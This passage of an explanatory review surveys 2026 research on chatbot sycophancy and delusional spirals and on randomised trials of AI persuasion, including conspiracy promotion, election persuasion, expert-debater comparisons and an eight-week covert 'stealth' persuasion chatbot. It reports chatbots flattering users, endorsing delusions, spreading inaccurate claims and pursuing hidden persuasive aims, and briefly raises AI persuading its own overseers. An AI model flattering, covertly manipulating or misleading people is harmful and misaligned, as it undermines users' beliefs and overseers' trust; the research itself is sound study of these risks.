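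With both remedies together, a small effect remained once π reached 0.2. Informed users were more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery. They compare this to a finding in economics that a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

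But the informed user's risk is small. Because she is right about how the chatbot works, a general rule of probability limits how often she can be badly wrong. She can become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

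The larger effect depends on a user who does the arithmetic perfectly but never doubts the chatbot, however often it agrees with her, and has no other source of information. Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, real people will be too. But real people can ask a friend, read a newspaper or try another chatbot, and Allan Brooks escaped his belief by doing the last of these. On the other hand, some real people respond to warning signs worse than the informed user does. Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe, both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but carried on regardless.

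### The feedback loop, isolation and vulnerability

The Bayesian model leaves out loneliness, affection and illness. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) makes these central to its account of how a chatbot could contribute to psychosis. Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The team includes psychiatrists who have seen this pattern in the chatbot use of patients with emerging psychosis and mania, and researchers at Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

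Their loop begins when a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and expresses the suspicion more strongly. The chatbot's next reply builds on that message, so it is likely to affirm the suspicion more strongly too. People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and readily attribute feelings and intentions to a chatbot that writes like a person. The loop can therefore strengthen both the suspicion and the belief that the chatbot is a friend who understands.

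Isolation removes the people who would normally interrupt this process. Lonely people are more likely to turn to a chatbot, which never rejects them and makes no demands of its own. If it replaces human company, they have fewer chances to hear that an idea sounds strange. This could explain why people around the user often notice the change too late, or why the user comes to suspect them as part of the delusion.

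The user's vulnerability also matters. People with psychosis often "jump to conclusions", forming confident beliefs on very little evidence. In the Bayesian model, the user needs a surplus of 12 alarming reports because each multiplies her odds by 1.5. Someone who jumps to conclusions might react as if each report tripled the odds, and would then need only five. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that social anxiety and insecure attachment may also increase the risk, by making a chatbot more appealing than people.

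To test whether a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia in a loop, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch and another copy play the chatbot. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The effect was slightly stronger from user to chatbot (0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37). The experiment shows that two language models can produce such a loop, but the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model playing a worried employee may not react as a person would. The researchers call many aspects of their account speculative.

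Some evidence comes from real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) applies statistical models to the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported harm. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the users' rate. A model in which each side influenced the other fitted the data much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This is consistent with the feedback account but does not prove it. Nobody randomised the chatbot's replies, and a topic that came up earlier could have affected both sides. Everyone in the sample had already been through a delusional spiral.

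### Experiments in which agreement raised confidence

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested the central idea of the Bayesian theory on people. They gave 557 online participants a version of a classic psychology puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. A typical guess is "numbers that go up by two", but the actual rule was that all three must be even. Over three rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied further examples, and participants stated their guess and how sure they were. Every example was supposed to fit the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people only by its choice of examples.

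| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm the participant's guess. Participants became slightly more confident in an answer that was nearly always wrong. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Compliments may therefore have misled participants less than examples such as 8-10-12, which fit both the guess and the rule and so couldn't show that the guess was wrong. The experiment supports the theory's claim that selected truths can make people overconfident. But it took only about five minutes,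 and participants had no attachment to a rule about even numbers.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The agreeable version of the chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

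In the third experiment, people who talked with the agreeable version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, 25% higher than the other group. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where ratings of being in the right were 43% and 62% higher. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect.

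These are the clearest experimental results on the harm of sycophancy, but they compare a chatbot that took the user's side with one that opposed it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The agreeable chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, or the critical one may have made them more humble, or both. The third experiment also can't show that people came to believe something false, because nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts.

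In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had each of 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the default version, which makes the direction of the effect easier to see. They also measured how often each version answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

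| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. The main difference was that the objective version, which was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, lowered people's confidence more often than the default did. That fits the idea that ordinary chatbots fail to prompt healthy doubt. But making the chatbot even more sycophantic than the default did not make drops in confidence rarer, and if anything made them more common. Each group had only about 50 people, so the gap between 3.6% and 13.9% comes from roughly 15 discussions.

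### Experiments in which agreement did not push people further

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), is the most direct challenge to the theory. About 1,500 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once, talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that imitated ordinary consumer products, or talked with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

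The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. Yet after chatting, people who leaned in opposite directions made decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat. Their decisions should have ended up further apart if they had taken the arguments at face value, as the basic Bayesian user does. A full 82% of 249 researchers had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

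More agreement made the advice worse. The extra-sycophantic version was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and it brought people's views together less than the ordinary version did. Yet it did not leave those views significantly further apart than no chat did. Because Conlon and Schwardmann randomised the level of sycophancy, this is good evidence that agreement pushes people towards their existing leaning, as the theory holds. In these tasks, however, the useful information in the conversation outweighed that push. People who talked with the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

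Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and discount it, much as the informed Bayesian does. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did, which supports this explanation. Experience may therefore offer some protection, though frequent users may differ in other ways.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The chatbot had instructions to defend one side in some conversations and no assigned position in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro later read the transcripts and judged whether the chatbot had been sycophantic.

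Sycophancy appeared in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the group, but was not associated with opinion change. People who talked with a sycophantic chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and found the chatbot more persuasive, but their opinions did not shift any more than other people's. Even when GPT-4o was not assigned a position, it shifted people by an average of 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. If it had only reinforced what each person already thought, supporters and opponents of feminism would have moved in opposite directions.

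This result is weaker evidence than it looks because Frantzi and colleagues randomised the chatbot's position but not its sycophancy. Only about one in ten conversations was free of sycophancy, so there were few to compare with the rest, and those few may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked whether sycophancy had opposite effects on people with opposite views, as the theory would imply, and found no clear sign that it did.

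### Whether people want more agreement

If people preferred ever more flattering chatbots, competition could make the problem worse. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the agreeable version more than the critical one and were 13% more willing to use it again. Naveed and Fain's participants were also less satisfied with the objective version (3.8 out of 5) than with the default (4.4). But they did not rate the two sycophantic versions any higher than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

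These results suggest that people dislike a chatbot that agrees less than they are used to, but do not want one that agrees more. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Developers may therefore have little commercial reason to add flattery, but they risk annoying users if they remove it.

### Why theory and experiment differ

No experiment has come close to the conditions in which a spiral is supposed to happen, and the most obvious difference is time. In the Bayesian model, going from 50% to 99% confidence takes at least 12 rounds. Conversations lasted four or five rounds in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, between three and four in Naveed and Fain's, and eight in Cheng's. Allan Brooks talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours.

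But time can't be the whole explanation, because the basic Bayesian user would already have moved from 50% to 84% after four alarming reports in a row. Even a short experiment should therefore detect the start of a drift. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks drifted the other way, so most people are evidently less trusting than that user, at least on everyday decisions.

Longer trials are rare. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* describes a four-week trial in which the kind of chatbot people were assigned made no significant difference.

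According to the same 2026 paper, heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But they chose how much to use it, so their loneliness may have come first.

The participants also differ from the people the feedback account is mainly about, who are isolated or prone to psychosis. None of these experiments set out to recruit such people, and online volunteers are mostly healthy adults. Researchers also report averages. If long conversations with an agreeable chatbot made one person in 10,000 delusional, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably include no such person, and the average would not change.

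Studies also differ in whether they measure changes in opinion or in confidence. Someone can keep the same opinion but become harder to argue with, which a count of changed opinions would miss. Confidence is the more relevant measure for delusions. But rising confidence is not always a bad sign. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also became more confident, and on questions with a correct answer, their added confidence was justified.

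Whether a chatbot's agreement causes false beliefs may depend most on the subject of the conversation. A chatbot has a good deal of information about investments and tax, so even a flattering one can tell users something that improves their decisions. It has no information about whether a user's colleagues are plotting against them, so it can offer little except agreement or doubt. In the logs of people who reported harm, Moore and colleagues found that chatbots often flattered users and sometimes dismissed evidence against their beliefs. The basic Bayesian model assumes a user who hears only from the chatbot and trusts it completely. This describes someone choosing an investment poorly, but may better describe an isolated person with a private suspicion.

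Researchers could test this without trying to make anyone ill, because no participant would be given a more sycophantic chatbot than the one they already use. They could recruit heavy chatbot users at risk of psychosis, give a random half a less agreeable version, and compare how firmly the two groups hold unusual beliefs some months later.

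## Randomised trials of AI persuasion

Persuasion trials test a chatbot that argues for a position the researchers have chosen, rather than one that agrees with the user. Well over 100,000 people have taken part in such trials. A single conversation often moves opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than campaign adverts or expert human persuaders usually produce in similar tests. In the longest follow-up so far, most of the shift had faded within ten months.

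### The standard trial

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed change in government policy, from 0 to 100. They then talk for about ten minutes with a randomly assigned chatbot, either a persuasive or a neutral one, and rate the statement again. Researchers estimate the persuasive effect with an equation of roughly this form:

second rating = constant + b × first rating + effect of the persuasive chatbot + chance variation

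The first rating, taken before the chat, lets researchers allow for each person's starting opinion. This makes a small effect much easier to detect, because people's opinions differ from one another far more than a short chat changes them. Researchers could manage without this rating, since random assignment already makes the two groups alike on average.

The control group has a neutral chat with the AI because ratings can change even without persuasion. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, and the control group shows how large this shift is likely to be. Comparing against this group also removes any general effect of talking with an AI. However, participants may still try to please the researchers, since someone who has just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer the researchers want.

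### Conspiracy theories, for and against

The best-known early trial used a chatbot to weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs meet emotional needs and therefore resist evidence.

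To find out why the treatment worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts*. The chatbot did about as well when participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when its replies were half as long. A single tailored message also worked about as well as a conversation. The chatbot did much worse only when its instructions ruled out facts and reasoned argument.

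The same method can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. In the first of three experiments, which used a version of the model without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. These experiments had no neutral chat for comparison, so either figure could include a little drift. The gap of about 25 points between the two groups is still reliable, because people were assigned to them at random.

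Very large changes of mind were more often towards disbelief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. But participants who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger, and afterwards trusted AI more, than those who heard the case against.

When a second chatbot corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level, so these new beliefs were not delusions in the strict sense. In the third experiment, an instruction to use only accurate arguments greatly reduced the model's ability to promote a conspiracy theory, but anyone who wanted to mislead people would leave that instruction out.

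### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of political persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It compared several ways a model might become more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the study with several universities. It covered more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 political issues, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

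Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points. Post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o released some months apart differed by about 3.5 points, more than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The team also used post-training to make models more persuasive. Their most effective technique used a reward model, like the one in RLHF, except that it scored replies by how persuasive they were likely to be. The chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

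The prompt also affected how persuasive the models were. Of eight strategies, instructing the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. It was 27% more persuasive than a plain request to persuade, a gain of 2.3 points. Using information about the participants to personalise the messages, a common worry about AI propaganda, added less than one point on average.

The persuasive versions all had high information density, meaning they fitted many checkable claims into a conversation. They were also less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from about 78% to 62%. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the effect reached almost 16 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A model may start inventing facts when it is prompted for more than it can reliably supply.

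*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) casts some doubt on the advice to supply more facts. It tested seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants, and measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. The information prompt from the *Science* study gave no advantage on average across the models. In the second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

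Appeals to act may explain this result. Software ratings of the transcripts showed that GPT-5, when given the plain prompt, often urged people to do something, such as phone their representative. Conversations with such appeals had larger shifts, while named sources and numbers made no significant difference. These findings are only correlational, and the models may have made more appeals to people who were already being persuaded.

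Chen and colleagues also question the trials in which researchers barred models from using facts, because the ban might make a model argue worse in every way. The evidence still suggests that facts matter, since *Just the Facts* and the voter trial described next both found that models were much less persuasive without them. But a newer model may already supply enough facts, and telling it to supply more could leave less room for something that works better.

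### Voters and campaign adverts

Opinions about a candidate are harder to move than opinions about an obscure policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change how people felt about candidates. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, some 2,300 people talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people who favoured the other side by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates.

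PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift remained when the team contacted participants again some weeks later, and that the chatbots lost more than half their effect when they could not use facts. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. The researchers asked people how they intended to vote but could not check how they actually voted.

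In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with the kind of advert that campaigns already use to persuade voters. They randomly assigned some people to watch a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of lower tuition for illegal immigrants. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers had to take the advert's effect from an earlier study and adjust it for differences between the two groups of participants.

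An earlier study by an overlapping team found no significant difference between a chatbot and an advert, so newer models may well be more persuasive than older ones. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both of the new experiments, and xAI's Grok 4 was generally the least. The comparison favours the chatbots in one respect, because the typical conversation lasted seven turns and contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, far more than an advert can fit into a minute. A campaign can also show an advert to millions of people who never asked to see it.

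### AI against expert humans

OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion", according to The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*. Until 2026, however, most trials compared chatbots with members of the public with no special skill at persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the best human persuaders they could find. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

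Participants exchanged text messages with either a person or an AI, without knowing which. In three of the experiments, the subject was one of ten British policy proposals. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI's effect on opinions was about 13 points, well ahead of every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
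| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, held practice conversations and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still won, and no individual human had a higher estimated effect. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group.

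The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could have been chance.

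Slowing the AI down did close the gap. The debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over it, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore made a version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and keep its replies to about 51 words. Because models follow instructions about length only loosely, they reset the target every day with the formula

next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

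where E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the conversations already completed. If the AI had averaged 60 words halfway through, for example, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points. A true difference of more than about 1.7 points in either direction is unlikely. The AI that could write freely was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one.

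This is the best evidence that AI persuades mainly through the amount of information it supplies. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much. Across the 13 groups of humans and AIs compared, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%.

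Still, the slowed AI also wrote less and kept people waiting, so the researchers cannot attribute the whole change to the number of claims. The format may also have made the humans less persuasive, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and professional canvassers normally talk to people in person. A friend or family doctor whom the participant already trusts might also do better than a stranger.

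### Petitions and donations

People can change their opinion on a survey without committing to anything, so researchers have also asked them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), released in April and later published in *PNAS*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask people in Britain to sign a real petition. The study involved 14,779 people and eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

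Talking to the chatbot for about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organisation about 8p more of a small bonus payment. Opinions of the petition moved much less, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. Opinions changed most among participants who hadn't supported the cause, but the people the chatbot got to act were already supporters.

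The information prompt was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine every strategy raised it by 23.7 points. Across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05. With only 15 versions, the true correlation could be between about −0.5 and 0.5, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that whatever changes minds also changes behaviour.

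The fourth experiment in the study of expert persuaders tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could have been as low as 1.5p or as high as 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is much more certain. It came mostly from larger gifts, though the AI also persuaded more people to give.

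These actions required little money or effort. Giving away part of a £1 windfall is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly donation, and adding a signature takes less effort than voting.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants in the debater study to another survey. The 2,782 people who answered had had their conversations on policy five to ten months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

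Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Together, these results suggest that policy opinions steadily move back towards where they started after the conversation, though the studies used different issues and models. Reductions in conspiracy belief seem to last longer, perhaps because people rarely meet new arguments for a theory they have abandoned but keep hearing about politics.

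The small effect that remained months later is evidence that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, which would not explain a lasting effect. None of the trials shows whether the effects of regular conversations would accumulate or whether each conversation would only restore an effect that keeps fading.

### The pooled picture

Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, who worked on several of these trials, run the AI Trials Observatory, a continuously updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. It was first released in November 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that the review found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials aimed at reducing belief in conspiracy theories. If beliefs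 follow a bell curve, the middle person in the treated group would be as sceptical as someone at the 67th percentile of the control group.

That is a large effect for a short conversation, though smaller than the 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations that Costello and colleagues give for the original 2024 experiments. Some of the difference may come from measuring effects in standard deviations. In the trial with GPT-4o, a fall of 12.1 points amounted to 1.05 standard deviations, because everyone began unsure and their first ratings were close together. If the standard deviation had been 24 points, the same fall would have been an effect of only 0.5. The Observatory's average also does not measure persuasion on policies or candidates, where there is no conspiracy theory to correct.

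### Paid participants and assigned topics

Nearly all these trials paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had picked. This measures well how persuasive a conversation is once it takes place, but it removes the main obstacle to persuasion outside a survey, which is getting people to talk at all. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how willingly people would keep up long political discussions with a chatbot in their own time.

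The size of the obstacle matters more than the difference between one persuader and another. Suppose a campaign got 5% of voters to talk with its chatbot several months before an election, and 1.9 points of the effect survived. Averaged over the whole electorate, the shift would be

0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1 points.

Doubling the number of people reached would help a campaign as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness, and a rival with its own chatbot could cancel out the gain. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments into people's everyday use of it for eight weeks, and the effect was about a tenth as large as that of a single overt conversation.

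The topics also make persuasion easier. Few people have a settled opinion on a little-known policy proposal, and one new fact may be enough to change their minds. The smaller shifts that Lin and colleagues found among American voters are probably a better guide to a national election than the 13-point shift in the debater study.

People may also be more suspicious outside a trial. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants before they talked with a persuasive chatbot, which reduced the chatbot's effect by about 46%. But in *Just the Facts*, the chatbot was just as effective against conspiracy theories after participants had learned its aim. Perhaps a warning works only if it also tells people what to watch for, or perhaps it has less effect when the facts clearly support the chatbot's position.

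A paid survey could also understate the danger. Participants used an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas many people use the same one every day and have come to trust it. Most of the trials did not use models that a developer had specifically trained to persuade.

### When persuasion is a harm

Changing someone's mind with good evidence isn't harmful, and democracies depend on it. A chatbot that talks someone out of a false conspiracy theory has probably helped them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) found that as many as 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In trials with 2,858 people, conversations with AI strengthened belief in true information and weakened belief in misinformation as much as searching the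 internet did.

The clearest case of harm is persuasion by false claims, and participants are poor at spotting it. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people felt they had learned as much from the false ones. Audiences therefore provide little protection against false claims, and accuracy depends on whoever trains and instructs the model.

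A chatbot that says only true things can still mislead people by choosing which ones to present, as the Bayesian model of sycophancy showed. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that chatbots should be compared with the persuasion people would otherwise encounter, much of which is already selective or misleading. On that view, a chatbot that makes a one-sided but mostly accurate case could be better than an attack advert and still worse than an impartial briefing.

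Hidden motives are a separate problem. People can discount what a chatbot writes if they know a campaign runs it, but they have no reason to if they think it is neutral. Chen and colleagues regard persuasion itself as legitimate and see the danger in particular uses, such as foreign interference, spreading misinformation and manipulating vulnerable people. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI with aims of its own might persuade the people responsible for checking it.

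Even honest persuasion could do harm if it gave too much influence to a few organisations. Cheap and effective advocacy might help a small charity compete with a rich one, or it might help whoever can pay for the best model. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could still favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

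## Persuasion in everyday chatbot use

In most persuasion trials, researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. In November 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, of Columbia and Yale, reported a study in which people chose what to use a chatbot for. Over eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of one policy. This barely changed their minds, while a single overt conversation had about ten times the effect.

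### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search and a voice mode, for people to use in place of ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another chatbot could provide a document describing their preferences.

The first four weeks were for building familiarity. Participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

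- 1,422 people used a stealth chatbot, with a confidential instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone;
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout;
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

The stealth chatbot could mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. A second model checked each mention and deleted closing paragraphs where the mention seemed forced. During these eight weeks, participants in every group earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

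Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give the stealth chatbot a good chance of persuading people. American politicians seldom discuss UBI, so few voters have firm opinions on it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. An AI company might also want to promote it. Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

### One point against twenty-one

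| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The last row shows the survey answers as votes, with neutral answers counted as votes against. On that measure, the stealth effect could have been anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points, including zero. The shift of 0.034 standard deviations was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for movement in just the expected direction. The researchers had registered that test in advance.

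Trials of single conversations cannot show whether persuasion builds up with regular exposure. In this experiment it did not seem to, since seven weekly surveys detected no effect and no upward trend.

### Two bottlenecks

One obstacle was that UBI seldom came up. The stealth chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, or little more than twice per person in eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and began suggesting economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw UBI mentioned. Most other political issues would have offered fewer opportunities to raise them. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

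The other obstacle was that people who did encounter the argument hardly moved. To estimate the effect on them, Velez and colleagues started from this relationship:

average effect on the whole group = share who met the argument × effect on those who met it

Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who met the argument by 51 percentage points. (This is less than 60 because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing its assigned side.) The effect on those people was therefore

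0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

assuming that the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone who did not meet the argument. That is still only about a fifth of 0.36. Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the weakness of each exposure explains a factor of about five.

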